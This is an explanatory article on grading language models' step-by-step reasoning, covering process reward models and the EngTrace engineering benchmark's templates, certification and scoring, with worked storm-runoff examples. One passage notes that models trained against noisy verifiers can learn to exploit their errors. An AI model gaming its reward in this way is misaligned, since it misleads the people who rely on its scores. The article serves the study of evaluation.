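# Checking language models' reasoning step by step in engineering problems

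## Why a symbolic reasoning step can be checked

Large language models usually solve a calculation problem in writing, by stating a formula, substituting the numbers, working out intermediate values and carrying them forward until they reach an answer. These steps are called the derivation. People grade the responses to compare models and to train them, since training can reinforce responses that earn good grades. Grading only the final answer is called outcome supervision, and grading the individual steps is called process supervision. A verifier is the program or model that decides whether an answer or step is correct. Many steps in engineering problems consist of equations and numbers, so ordinary code can do much of the verifying.

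### Two rewards

Outcome supervision has a very simple reward:

R = 1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise R = 0.

Process supervision gives every step a score and adds the scores up. For a derivation of n steps:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ.

The outcome reward is the one-step case of this sum. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), expresses the general training objective as a sum over a model's actions. With only one action, the sum reduces to a single reward at the end. Some systems instead multiply the step scores or keep only the lowest, so one bad step gives the whole solution a low score.

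A ten-step derivation with an error only in the last line gets an outcome reward of 0, the same as nonsense, while a step-by-step score would give it nine points out of ten. A derivation with a wrong step that still reaches the right number gets the full outcome reward. Outcome rewards are still popular because they are easy to compute, since a program only has to compare the answer with a stored one. Most reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on rewards that come from checking its output, uses outcome rewards.

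### Step labels from people and from samples

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of supervision. The DeepMind researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with a correct final answer contained a wrong step. A model that learned from final-answer correctness got 23.5% of the answers wrong, compared with 22.3% for a model that learned to imitate human-written solutions. The models differed more in how often their correct answers came from flawed solutions, at 19.8% for the first and 11.4% for the second, although the human raters disagreed often enough to leave wide margins around both figures. The team's best system reduced that rate to 3.4%,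 from 14.0% in the best earlier work.

Uesato and colleagues asked people to mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions because they lacked "reliable programmatic means" of judging intermediate steps. Such step labels can train a process reward model, which predicts whether each step of a solution is correct.

OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with far more labels and harder problems, from the MATH dataset. Labellers marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the team released the labels as PRM800K. The process reward model then picked one of many sampled solutions to each test problem. Its picks had the correct final answer on 78.2% of a 500-problem subset, well ahead of an outcome-trained reward model and of a majority vote among the samples. Lightman and colleagues also saw "no simple way to automate process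 supervision". *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains on part of their dataset.

Human labels are expensive, and later in 2023 a third group replaced them with automatic ones. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) redefined a good step as one from which the correct answer can still be reached. To label a step, the group cut the solution off after it and had a second model, the completer, finish the problem several times. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer and 0 if none does. The soft label is the fraction that do, so three successes in eight continuations give a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.375. Step rewards from the resulting reward model raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%. Rewards from an outcome-trained model raised it to 81.8%.

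### Why these labels are noisy and travel badly

Wang and colleagues checked the labels of 160 steps by hand. With four continuations per step, the hard label was right 86% of the time. More continuations made it less accurate, because each one is another chance to reach the right answer from a wrong step.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that sampled continuations estimate how likely a solution is to succeed, whereas a process reward model is supposed to evaluate the current step. A wrong step can be labelled correct because a capable completer repairs the error, and a correct step can be labelled wrong because a weak completer makes a mistake later. *SCAN* (2025) also attributes most of the mislabelling to the completer's limits.

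Label errors make a trained reward model worse at finding the first wrong step in a solution, or at recognizing that the solution is sound. Zhang and colleagues scored this with F1, here the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones. A model trained on the Math-Shepherd labels scored 28.9 out of 100, and one trained on their own larger set of sampled labels scored 40.1. Labels from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to act as verifier, raised the score to 46.5. The human labels of PRM800K gave the highest score, 56.5, with the least data of the four. Human labels also contain errors, and *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the accuracy of PRM800K at around 80%. Errors matter more once a model trains against the verifier, because the model can learn to exploit them instead of reasoning better, as *VeriGate* (2026) describes.

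Most of this work was done in mathematics, and the reward models do less well in other subjects. Zeng and colleagues used a strong mathematical process reward model to weight the votes among sampled solutions in 14 subjects. Compared with a plain majority vote, this raised accuracy by 4.80 percentage points in mathematics and by an average of 0.71 in the other subjects. The gains were 2.94 points in physics and 2.00 in chemistry, but only about a third of a point each in law and philosophy. Lightman and colleagues also found that their reward model beat a majority vote on school-level examinations, scoring 86.7% against 82.2% on 45 physics questions and 80.0% against 71.7% on 60 chemistry questions. A verifier trained on mathematics therefore keeps some of its value in subjects that involve calculation. It probably helps with engineering calculations too, though it is hard to tell from these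 figures by how much.

Training on many subjects does not make a reward model reliable at checking steps either. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a model trained on step labels from 14 subjects, including engineering, reached an F1 of 49.45 at finding the first error. It handled 77.09% of the flawed solutions correctly but only 36.40% of the sound ones, finding fault with nearly two sound solutions in three. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared step-scoring and outcome-scoring models over 14 subjects and saw no advantage for step scoring outside mathematics. They blame noisy labels and errors that accumulate as solutions get longer. For example, a verifier that is right about each step 95% of the time, independently, is right about all of twenty steps only 36% of the time.

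Cleaner labels help a learned verifier only somewhat. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a reward model on program-generated symbolic reasoning problems, where the validity of every step was known exactly. The model's F1 on mathematical solutions rose from 4.1 to 19.2, which is still low, so what it learned from the symbolic problems carried over only weakly.

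### What a program needs

All the verifiers discussed so far predict whether a step is correct. Another option is to execute the step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) describes process reward models as extending reward modelling to individual steps, and programmatic checks as extending reward verification to them. A programmatic check needs no labelled steps and has no training distribution that a step could fall outside, but it only works on steps that a program can execute.

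For a program to check a reasoning step, each symbol or number in the step must have a defined meaning, and the rule that connects them must be one a computer can run. The program must also be able to recompute the result or compare it with a value it already has. The line "total area = 5.0 + 10.0 = 15.0 hectares" meets all these conditions, while "The site drains fast, so expect a high peak" meets none, although it may well be sound engineering advice.

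A symbolic reasoning step can be checked in three ways. A local check tests whether a displayed result follows from the numbers or formulas written beside it, and requires only the response and a calculator. A reference check tests whether a displayed value or formula matches one in a known correct derivation, which someone has to supply beforehand. An applicability check tests whether the rule used in the step is the right one for the physical situation.

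A local check can pass a step that follows from a false premise. *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes this limit for a related kind of check. A language model solves logic puzzles one claim at a time, and a program rejects any claim that contradicts those it has already accepted. The program guarantees only consistency, so it accepts an invented claim that contradicts none of the accepted claims.

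Reference checks close part of that gap, but they can be no more reliable than the reference. Uesato and colleagues found human labels more useful than an earlier method that compared intermediate results with a worked solution by string matching. Wang and colleagues tested a similar rule, which accepts a step if its number appears in a reference solution, and found it right on 75.0% of steps, compared with 85.0% for their sampled labels. A solution written for people follows one route and may omit some intermediate quantities, so a reference for machine matching has to be more complete.

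Both checks are mechanical because everything they compare is already on the page or in a file. Whether a formula applies depends on the physical situation, and the formula does not include its own conditions of use, so a program can test them only if someone has written them down. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that generates engineering problems with full derivations, includes some of these conditions. For a problem about a liquid film running down a surface, it redraws the random values until the film's Reynolds number, a measure of inertia against viscosity that indicates whether a flow stays smooth, is below 1,500. This ensures that the formula in the worked solution is valid for every problem generated. One line of code could make the same comparison on a model's response and reject a step that applies the smooth-flow formula at a Reynolds number of 3,000,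 but only because a person knew which number matters and where the limit lies.

Checking the arithmetic is no substitute for encoded conditions. Gull and colleagues inserted 60 misstated rules before correct answers, and their deterministic checks flagged none of them. Four LLM judges marked at most about a third of the rules as errors.

### Storm runoff from two kinds of ground

A small drainage problem, similar in form to one that Gull and colleagues generate, makes the differences concrete. Rain falls at 72 mm/h on two adjoining pieces of land. One covers 5.0 hectares and has a runoff coefficient of 0.30, meaning that 30% of the rain runs off; the other covers 10.0 hectares and has a coefficient of 0.80. The task is to find the peak flow of stormwater by the rational method, a standard formula for small catchments:

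Q = C × i × A / 360

Q is the flow in cubic metres per second, C is the runoff coefficient, i is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and A is the area in hectares. Dividing by 360 only converts the units. One millimetre of rain on one hectare is 10 cubic metres of water, and 10 cubic metres per hour is 1/360 of a cubic metre per second.

The derivation has three steps:

1. Total area: 5.0 + 10.0 = 15.0 hectares.
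2. Area-weighted coefficient: (0.30 × 5.0 + 0.80 × 10.0) / 15.0 = 9.5 / 15.0 = 0.633.
3. Peak flow: 0.633 × 72 × 15.0 / 360 = 1.90 cubic metres per second.

An outcome grader compares the final number with 1.90 and returns 1 or 0. A step grader can check three values. The table applies both graders to this derivation and four others. A derivation gets one point for each step that passes the local check and one for each reference value (15.0, 0.633 and 1.90) that it states. The first four derivations begin with the total area.

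| Derivation | Final answer | Outcome reward | Local check | Reference check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, as above | 1.90 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Slip: 9.5 / 15.0 = 0.663 | 1.99 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Plain average: (0.30 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.55 | 1.65 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Plain average, then 0.55 × 72 × 15.0 / 360 = 1.90 | 1.90 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Separate flows: 0.30 + 1.60 = 1.90 | 1.90 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

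The outcome grader marks both the slip and the plain average as wrong, but the local check distinguishes them. For the slip, it fails only the line with the swapped digits and passes the next line, because 0.663 × 72 × 15.0 / 360 is 1.99. The reference check marks both 0.663 and 1.99 as wrong, so it doesn't show that the first error caused the second. For the plain average, every line of arithmetic is correct, so the local check finds no errors, and only the reference check's comparison with 0.633 reveals the wrong rule.

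The fourth derivation is a lucky guess that reaches the correct final answer through flawed reasoning, and the outcome grader gives it full marks. Both step checks detect the flaw, but on the reference check, adding up the points still ranks it above the derivation with the slip, by two points to one. How the scores are combined therefore matters as much as the checks. If each derivation received its lowest step score instead, both would get zero.

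In the last row, the response computes the flow from each piece of land separately, 0.30 × 72 × 5.0 / 360 = 0.30 and 0.80 × 72 × 10.0 / 360 = 1.60, and adds the two. This is correct, and some engineers would prefer it. But it never mentions 0.633 or the total area, so a reference check that stores only one route gives it a single point. Anyone who scores derivations against a reference has to decide whether to store several routes, ask a judge about the missing values, or accept that the score measures closeness to one route.

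A usable checker also allows a small tolerance for rounding and converts between common units. A response that rounds the coefficient to 0.63 gets 1.89, which a checker that accepts only 1.90 would mark wrong. A response that gives the flow as 1,900 litres per second is correct but uses a different unit.

None of the checks tests whether the rational method suits this site. The formula C × i × A is suitable only if all 15 hectares feed the outlet at the same moment, under one steady rate of rain. If the storm ends before water from the far edge arrives, that condition isn't met, and 1.90 is a correct evaluation of an unsuitable formula. A program could compare the storm's duration with the time water needs to cross the site if the problem gave both and someone had encoded the comparison. The problem gives neither, and it specifies the rational method, so the method's suitability is taken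 as given.

### Where engineering fits and where it does not

Engineering calculations suit symbolic checking better than most reasoning does. Their quantities have names and standard symbols, so a program can usually tell which number is the runoff coefficient and which is the area. Textbooks give the governing equations in a form that a few lines of code can run. Each result tends to feed the next, so a checker can test several intermediate results as well as the final answer. Units add a test that pure mathematics lacks. Someone who forgets to divide by 360 in the runoff formula gets 684 millimetre-hectares per hour instead of a flow in cubic metres per second.

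Symbolic checking mainly suits examination-style problems. Gull and colleagues designed their problems in this style because a program has to be able to compute the whole derivation. The runoff problem gave the design storm, the division of the land into two parts, a coefficient for each part and the method. On a real site, making those choices is most of the job, and two competent engineers may make them differently. The decisions that follow the calculation are no easier to check. The flow of 1.90 cubic metres per second does not determine how large a pipe to lay or how often a street may flood, since those also depend on cost and on how much risk the owner accepts.

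Bhat sets the same limit on programmatic step checks in general, which apply where code can check intermediate outputs but not where quality is a matter of judgement. Researchers who want to grade the modelling itself still tend to use a language model. *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) has a model set up the physics first and calculate afterwards, and an LLM judge scores both parts against a list of criteria. An LLM judge may be the only practical choice for the set-up at present, but code could do much of the checking of the calculation.

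## EngTrace: generating problems together with their full derivations

A reference check needs a complete and correct derivation for every problem. Writing thousands by hand would take a long time, and some would contain mistakes. Gull and colleagues generate the derivations for EngTrace with templates, which are programs that sample the numbers for a problem, then write both the question and its worked solution, the gold trace. Both come from the same calculation, so a copying error can't make them disagree.

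### How a template works

A template does four things in order:

1. It samples the inputs, which can be quantities, materials or the layout of a system. Constants and material properties come from published sources, such as the NIST Chemistry WebBook or a database of standard steel sections.
2. It tests whether the inputs describe a physically valid situation, and draws again until they do.
3. It computes every quantity in the solution, including the intermediate ones.
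4. It writes the values into the text of the question and of the gold trace.

EngTrace's template for the rational method, the runoff formula used earlier, includes a random choice that can add a step to the derivation. Suppose, to simplify, that the choice is between a site with one kind of ground and a site with two, and that rain falls at 60 mm/h on both.

| Sampled site | Gold trace | Peak flow (m³/s) |
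|---|---|---|
| 6.0 hectares, coefficient 0.85 | Flow: 0.85 × 60 × 6.0 / 360 = 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 4.0 hectares, coefficient 0.30, and 6.0 hectares, coefficient 0.85 | Coefficient: (0.30 × 4.0 + 0.85 × 6.0) / (4.0 + 6.0) = 0.63. Flow: 0.63 × 60 × 10.0 / 360 = 1.05 | 1.05 |

The first site's coefficient goes straight into the formula. For the second site, the solver has to know how to combine two coefficients, and a checker can look for the resulting intermediate value, 0.63, in the response.

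A template on pump reliability varies the derivation more. In the three-step version, a station has three pumps in series and stops at the first failure. The gold trace adds up the three failure rates and inverts the sum, so rates of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 per 1,000 hours give an average life of 1,000 / 0.50 = 2,000 hours. In the four-step version, two identical pumps run in parallel and the system fails only when both have failed. If each pump lasts θ hours on average, the first failure comes after θ/2 hours on average. The template assumes exponentially distributed lifetimes, so past use doesn't affect how much longer a pump is expected to last. The surviving pump therefore lasts another θ hours on average, and the answer is 1.5θ, or 3,000 hours for θ = 2,000.

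### Keeping the sampled problems valid

Numbers drawn blindly can produce a problem with no sensible answer. In the simplest queueing problem, customers arrive at a rate λ and one server handles them at a rate μ. The average time a customer spends in the system is

W = 1 / (μ − λ).

With 10 arrivals an hour and capacity to serve 12 an hour, W is half an hour. If the two numbers are swapped, the formula gives minus half an hour, but the real queue would grow without limit. The template therefore has to keep the utilization, λ/μ, below one.

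Resonance problems need a similar constraint. When a force shakes a mass on an undamped spring at r times its natural frequency, the amplitude is 1/|1 − r²| times the displacement under a steady force. The formula divides by zero at r = 1 and is very sensitive to rounding near that point. At r = 0.99 the factor is about 50, but a solver who rounds r to 1.0 gets no answer.

Other constraints decide what a problem tests. Sampling a signal too sparsely can make a fast wave look like a slow one, which is called aliasing. In one question from the evaluation set, the solver keeps every third sample of a wave, and the gold answer is cos(15πn/8). At every whole number n this equals cos(πn/8), a much slower wave, because 15π/8 is π/8 short of a full turn. Some questions also ask whether aliasing occurred, so the template has to control which case it generates.

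### What the benchmark covers

EngTrace has 150 templates, 30 each for chemical, civil, electrical, industrial and mechanical engineering. They cover 15 domains, such as thermodynamics and structural analysis, and 42 narrower areas. The problems are modelled on those in standard textbooks. Gull and colleagues rate 58 templates as easy, 58 as intermediate and 34 as advanced. The evaluation set contains 15 instances of each template, 2,250 in all.

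Each template has 15 instances. In 92 templates, the instances follow more than one reasoning path, and in 36 of these they follow at least six. The other 58 templates use the same derivation for every instance and change only the inputs. Nearly half of all instances have at least four milestones, which are values that appear in the gold trace but not in the question.

Fifteen instances of one template are much more alike than fifteen unrelated problems, so Gull and colleagues treat the template as the unit of analysis in their statistics. The benchmark in effect samples 150 kinds of problem, and the repeated instances show how reliably a model solves each kind.

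### From arithmetic to engineering

The template method came to engineering from school arithmetic. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 test questions from GSM8K into templates. Each template marks the names and numbers that can change, gives each number a range, and includes conditions such as divisibility to keep the answers whole numbers. The original numbers had to satisfy these conditions and reproduce the original answer. Sampling each template 50 times produced 50 versions of the 100-question test.

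Models' scores varied across the versions even though the required reasoning stayed the same. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B, a small open model, and about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. These gaps are weaker evidence of fragile reasoning than they seem, because chance alone could produce them. If a model had an independent 80% chance of solving each question, its scores on 100-question tests would have a standard deviation of four points, and its best and worst scores over 50 such tests would typically be about 18 points apart.

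For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original GSM8K questions lay on the high side of this spread. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation, meaning that some test questions had entered the models' training data. The original numbers may also have been slightly easier, although the team kept the new ranges close to them.

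*GSM-Symbolic* graded final answers. *FinChain* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to finance and included the intermediate steps in the reference. Its code computes each step of a compound-interest problem, for example, along with the final balance. Its 290 templates cover 58 topics, from corporate finance to cryptocurrencies, and the solutions average two steps at the basic level and about four at the advanced level. A language model helped draft the templates. Ten financial experts then reviewed all of them, according to *A model can land the right financial answer and botch every step* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where many of the researchers work. Most of the faults the experts flagged were in how numbers and units were displayed, and few were in the logic. *RusFinChain* (2026) has since adapted the method to Russian, because the original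 covers only English and American financial conventions.

*EngChain* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), the first version of EngTrace, appeared in November 2025. Some of the same researchers worked on both. EngChain had 90 templates in chemical, electrical and mechanical engineering. A program compared each step of a response with the steps of the gold trace, and an LLM judge then classified the gold steps that had no match.

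The best model on final answers got 63.1% of them right, while the best score for matching the gold steps was only 19.32 out of 100. Gull and colleagues first read this gap as models being "right for the wrong reasons", but their LLM judge classified 73.94% of 4,118 mismatches from one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as valid alternatives to the gold trace. For that model, at least, the low score seems to have come largely from solving problems in other ways, like the response that added two separate flows in the runoff example. The exact share is uncertain because it rests on a single LLM judge, and the team later found other LLM judges lenient towards wrong steps. EngTrace uses different scoring rules, which match intermediate values wherever they appear in a response.

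### Certifying the templates

If a template contains a wrong formula, every gold trace it generates is wrong, and a model that solves the problem correctly loses marks. Gull and colleagues put all 150 templates through automated checks, a screen by language models, and a review by domain experts.

For the automated checks, the team ran each template with 500 seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random draws. Every seed had to produce a problem without an error, and produce the same problem again in a separate run. A program also recomputed the calculations printed in the gold trace from the numbers beside them, and the team checked by hand the few kinds of line the program could not read. All 150 templates passed. However, the recomputation only checks each calculation against the numbers printed beside it, so a template that consistently used the wrong constant would still pass.

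Three language models then read each template's code and three of its instances. They scored physical plausibility, mathematical correctness and clarity from 1 to 5. A template failed if at least two models asked for human review or if its median score on any criterion was below 4. A template that did not fail was controversial if the models' scores differed too much. In the first round, 126 templates passed, 13 were controversial and 11 failed. The team checked the models' 45 specific claims against the code and found that 34 were correct. After revisions to the 24 flagged templates, 147 of the 150 templates passed and three were still controversial.

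The expert review was much more demanding. Three experts per branch each received the branch's 30 templates mixed with four deliberately faulty ones. They knew that there were planted defects but not which items contained them, and they did not see the language models' verdicts. For each item, an expert had to solve one instance by hand before an app revealed the solution. The expert could then read the code and four more instances before approving or rejecting the template. The planted defects were of four kinds:

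| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong constant | An exponent of 3/4 instead of 2/3 in Manning's formula for flow in an open channel |
| Wrong unit conversion | Kilopascals converted to pascals by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000 |
| Flipped sign | Water pressure in soil added to the total stress instead of subtracted from it |
| Wrong printed result | One support force of a beam printed 4% too high |

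The wrong constants, conversions and signs carried through the printed steps to the answer, while each wrong printed result affected only one line. Every expert rejected all four defects in their branch, for 60 correct rejections out of 60.

In the first round, at least one of the same experts also rejected 22 of the 150 real templates, and a majority rejected 15. After its second pass, the language-model screen had approved 147 templates, including all 15 of these, and still marked the other three as controversial. A majority of the experts had therefore rejected 10.2% of the templates that the screen approved.

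The screen was still worth running, because most of the specific complaints from its first round were justified. But passing the screen was poor evidence that a template was sound, even though the three models agreed closely about which templates needed human review. Their scores were closest to the experts' on mathematical correctness, where the medians differed by 0.187 points on average, compared with 0.587 for physical plausibility and 0.787 for clarity. This suggests that language models are more useful for checking a template's calculations than for judging whether its scenario is realistic or its question clear.

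*EngChain* had relied much more heavily on this kind of screening. A language model reviewed its 90 templates and flagged five, which the authors inspected and corrected. In EngTrace, all 22 templates that received a rejection belong to the three branches that *EngChain* covered. Those branches again have 90 templates in 20 areas, so many of them are probably revised versions of the *EngChain* templates. If so, the first version very likely contained more faults than its own review found. The civil and industrial experts approved all their templates in the first round, probably not out of carelessness, since they caught every planted defect.

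When an objection held up, the team revised the template and sent it back to the same three experts with a fresh instance to solve by hand. Certification took six rounds and ended with all three experts approving every template. One template rejected in the fifth round, about compressing organic compounds, sampled temperatures so high that the compounds would have decomposed. The team limited the temperatures, and the experts approved the template in the sixth round.

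The planted defects tested only whether experts notice wrong numbers, not whether they notice that a question leaves something out or gives too much away. Four certified templates have answers that a reader can work out from the wording of the question alone. Gull and colleagues kept them in the evaluation set, and removing them changes a model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

### What fresh numbers protect against

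A public set of fixed problems becomes less useful once its questions enter training data, because a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Templates make this harder, since new inputs usually change both the answer and the intermediate values, but a model may still recall the method. The project page of *EngChain* therefore goes too far in saying that randomization eliminates the risk of contamination, as does MBZUAI in describing *FinChain* as unaffected by leaks because it can always generate new instances.

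EngTrace adds two safeguards. Gull and colleagues draw the evaluation instances from a private 128-bit seed, which has too many possible values to guess, so having a template's code is not enough to reproduce the draw. They also publish SHA-256 hashes, which are short fingerprints of data, to commit to a test set without revealing it. Reconstructing a text from its hash is normally impractical, but anyone who later receives the text can compute the hash and confirm that nobody has altered it.

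A private seed protects less when a template has few possible instances. In the parallel version of the pump problem, θ is a whole number, and the code requires the answer, 1.5θ, to lie between 1,500 and 7,500 hours. That leaves at most 4,001 different problems. Someone with the code could generate all of them and train a model on them without knowing which ones the evaluation uses. Two templates had so few possible instances that the team had to widen their ranges to get 15 distinct ones.

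The larger gap is that a template's problem structure stays fixed, or varies only among the paths its author wrote. A model may have been trained on many problems of the same kind from textbooks and online solutions, and it may reproduce the usual method in response to familiar wording. To test the effect of wording, Gull and colleagues had a language model rephrase 450 questions without changing their numbers or symbols. Automated checks accepted 314 of the new versions. Domain experts then rejected 39 of those, mostly because the rewording had dropped or altered a qualifier that mattered to the physics or to the quantity asked for. This left 275 pairs of original and rephrased questions from 114 templates.

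None of the eleven models tested showed a statistically significant change in accuracy on the rephrased questions. For nine, the 90% confidence interval excluded a change of more than five percentage points in either direction. The results for the other two, Qwen3-235B-2507 and gpt-oss-20b, were too imprecise to exclude a change of that size. So most models' accuracy did not depend much on the exact wording, at least for the templates that could be successfully rephrased.

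The test provides little evidence about whether models memorized methods, because the rephrased problems kept their structure and numbers. How much that matters depends on the benchmark's purpose. Engineers also learn standard methods from textbooks, and a model that applies one correctly to new numbers has a useful skill. But a high score on familiar types of problem is weak evidence that a model could derive a method it had never seen. Testing that would require someone to write new templates for problems with a new structure.

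## EngTrace: scoring a response against the known derivation

EngTrace gives each response two scores, one for the final answer and one for how many of the values in the gold trace the response reaches. Two other checks flag suspect steps without changing either score. EngTrace does most of this by matching numbers, and uses a language model only when matching fails or a step needs to be read.

### The final answer

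The answer check compares a number in the response's final answer, ŷ, with the target from the gold trace, y. It accepts the number if some unit factor c satisfies

|c·ŷ − y| ≤ max{ 0.002·|y|, u(y), min[c·u(ŷ), 0.01·|y|] }.

- c converts units. It can be 1, a power of a thousand up to 10¹², 100, 60, 3,600, or the inverse of any of these.
- 0.002·|y| allows an error of 0.2% of the target.
- u(y) is one unit in the last digit of the target as printed, which is 0.01 for 1.90.
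- c·u(ŷ) is the same allowance for the response's own last digit, and it counts for at most 1% of the target.

For the runoff target of 1.90, these allowances are 0.0038, 0.01 and at most 0.019. An answer of 1.9 has no error and passes. An answer of 1.89, which is one unit off in the last digit, also passes, as does 1,900 litres per second, with c = 1/1,000. An answer of 2 is 0.10 away and fails. Without the cap it would pass, because the last digit of 2 is in the units place and the rule would allow any error up to 1. Rounding 1.90 to 2 is legitimate arithmetic, but a wrong answer of 2.3 also rounds to 2, so a grader that accepted 2 could be accepting a wrong answer.

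The rule is more lenient about signs and units. It compares absolute values, since engineers may differ on whether a downward deflection is positive or negative. It also tries every unit factor regardless of the unit stated in the response, so "1,900 cubic metres per second", the flow of a large river, would pass too. Gull and colleagues rescored the responses with stricter treatment of units and signs, along with several other refinements, and no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.8 percentage points. The extra allowances for last digits also matter little, as 93.1% of the accepted numbers were within 0.2% of their targets.

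Seventeen templates specify how to round the result, and responses to these must match the rounded result digit for digit. When an answer has several parts and only some are right, the response gets half the credit.

### Milestone coverage

The second score is

milestone coverage = milestones reached / all milestones.

A program searches the whole response for each milestone and counts it as reached if the value appears to within 0.5%, again allowing for unit factors. Values equal to 0, 1 or 2 don't count as milestones, presumably because they turn up in almost any solution. The milestones in the runoff problem are the total area of 15.0 hectares, the weighted coefficient of 0.633 and the peak flow of 1.90. A response that rounds the coefficient to 0.63 still reaches that milestone, since the error is 0.47%.

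If the program can't find a milestone, an LLM judge reads the response and classifies the value as reached, not needed or missing. The judge is MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a Xiaomi model from outside the evaluated families. It classifies 11% to 24% of the milestones, depending on the model under test, and raises each model's coverage by 0.019 to 0.045. Replacing it with Grok 4.6 on a sample of 201 responses changed each model's coverage by less than 0.02.

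Only the label "reached" earns credit. To test whether "not needed" should also count, the team multiplied 88 milestone values by 1.37 to make them wrong, then asked the judge about them. The judge labeled none of them "reached" but labeled 22 "not needed", so giving credit for both labels would have rewarded a quarter of the wrong values.

A wrong answer from Qwen3-235B-2507 shows how the program and the judge divide the scoring. The question asks for the viscosity of sulfur hexafluoride at 430 K and supplies the formula and its constants. The gold trace has seven milestones. The program matched one of them, 62,805.8, to 62.8058 in the response using a factor of 1,000. Of the remaining six, the judge classified two as reached, two as not needed and two, including the viscosity itself, as missing. Coverage was therefore 3/7, or 0.43.

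The two unneeded values, an energy parameter and a reduced temperature, are used to look up a constant that the question already gives. A flawless response that used the given constant could reach at most five of the seven milestones, so full coverage is not always a realistic standard, even on a problem with only one sensible method.

### Flags on individual steps

Milestone coverage is a reference check, while the arithmetic check is local. The arithmetic check recomputes each displayed calculation it can parse and flags the stated result if it isn't a correct rounding of the recomputed value. For example, it flags 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300, because the correct value is 0.95263, but it passes 0.9526.

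This is much stricter than the 0.2% allowed for answers, and it needs to be in order to catch incorrect steps inside correct answers. In a set of responses that experts had labelled, the strict rule found 42.7% of these steps, while a version with a 1% tolerance found 3.9%. Most of the errors that the strict rule finds in these steps are therefore very small.

To avoid penalizing responses that carry more digits than they display, the check doesn't require more precision than the displayed numbers can determine. For example, the line 0.63 × 72 × 15.0 / 360 = 1.90 should pass even though the displayed numbers give 1.89, because 0.63 may be rounded from 0.633. Only 12 of the 3,077 arithmetic flags on correct answers came from carried digits.

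The judged step check sends all remaining steps to the LLM judge, with the question and the gold trace. The judge labels each step as a conceptual error, a calculation error, a correct alternative or "other", and either kind of error raises a flag. This check is the only part of the evaluator that could detect a wrong rule when the numbers are correct.

### Three faulty runoff answers

Three example responses to the runoff problem all use rain at 72 mm/h and coefficients of 0.30 and 0.80. The first finds the right coefficient but miscalculates the runoff, writing 0.633 × 72 × 15.0 / 360 = 1.98. The second takes the plain average of the coefficients, 0.55, and gets 0.55 × 72 × 15.0 / 360 = 1.65. The third also takes the plain average, but its problem has two equal areas of 7.5 hectares, so the plain average is correct.

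| Response | Areas (hectares) | Final answer | Milestones matched | Arithmetic flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong product | 5.0 and 10.0 | 1.98, incorrect | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| Plain average | 5.0 and 10.0 | 1.65, incorrect | 1 of 3 | 0 |
| Plain average | 7.5 and 7.5 | 1.65, correct | 3 of 3 | 0 |

The evaluator diagnoses the multiplication error almost completely. The response reaches the area and the coefficient, and the arithmetic check flags the line where the calculation fails.

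When a response takes a plain average over unequal areas, as in the earlier comparison, only the missing reference values show where it went wrong. The coefficients should be weighted by area, as they are by Iowa's transportation department (Iowa DOT) and in *Mixed Land Use*, from the Texas department's (TxDOT's) manual. In a worked example from Iowa DOT, three surfaces of different sizes have a composite coefficient of 0.44. Their plain average would be about 0.55, a quarter too high.

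With equal areas, the weighted coefficient is (0.30 × 7.5 + 0.80 × 7.5) / 15.0 = 0.55, the same as the plain average. A solution that uses the plain average therefore passes every numerical check, and because every milestone is matched, the program doesn't consult the judge about coverage. The judge still evaluates the step in a separate check, but it has instructions to accept a factually correct step that takes a different path, and the plain average is factually correct here. A solver who noticed the equal areas could use the plain average as a shortcut, but the written solution may look the same if the solver didn't notice.

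A new instance with different areas distinguishes the two cases. The plain average ignores the areas, so with these coefficients and this rainfall it gives a flow of 1.65 however the 15 hectares are divided. If the areas are 3.0 and 12.0 hectares, the weighted coefficient is (0.30 × 3.0 + 0.80 × 12.0) / 15.0 = 0.700 and the flow is 2.10. Plain averaging then fails the answer check and misses two of the three milestones.

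When the areas are nearly equal, coverage can detect a wrong rule that the answer check misses. For 7.4 and 7.6 hectares, the gold trace has a coefficient of 0.553 and a flow of 1.66. An answer of 1.65 passes because it is one unit off in the last digit, but a coefficient of 0.55 narrowly misses its milestone because it is 0.54% too low.

EngTrace draws the two areas independently from 3.0 to 12.0 hectares, to one decimal place, so they are equal about once in 90 draws. A model that always took the plain average would get most of the template's two-part sites wrong. On a benchmark with one fixed version of each problem, the chosen numbers could happen to make the plain average correct, and the mistake would not lower any model's score.

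### Agreement with experts

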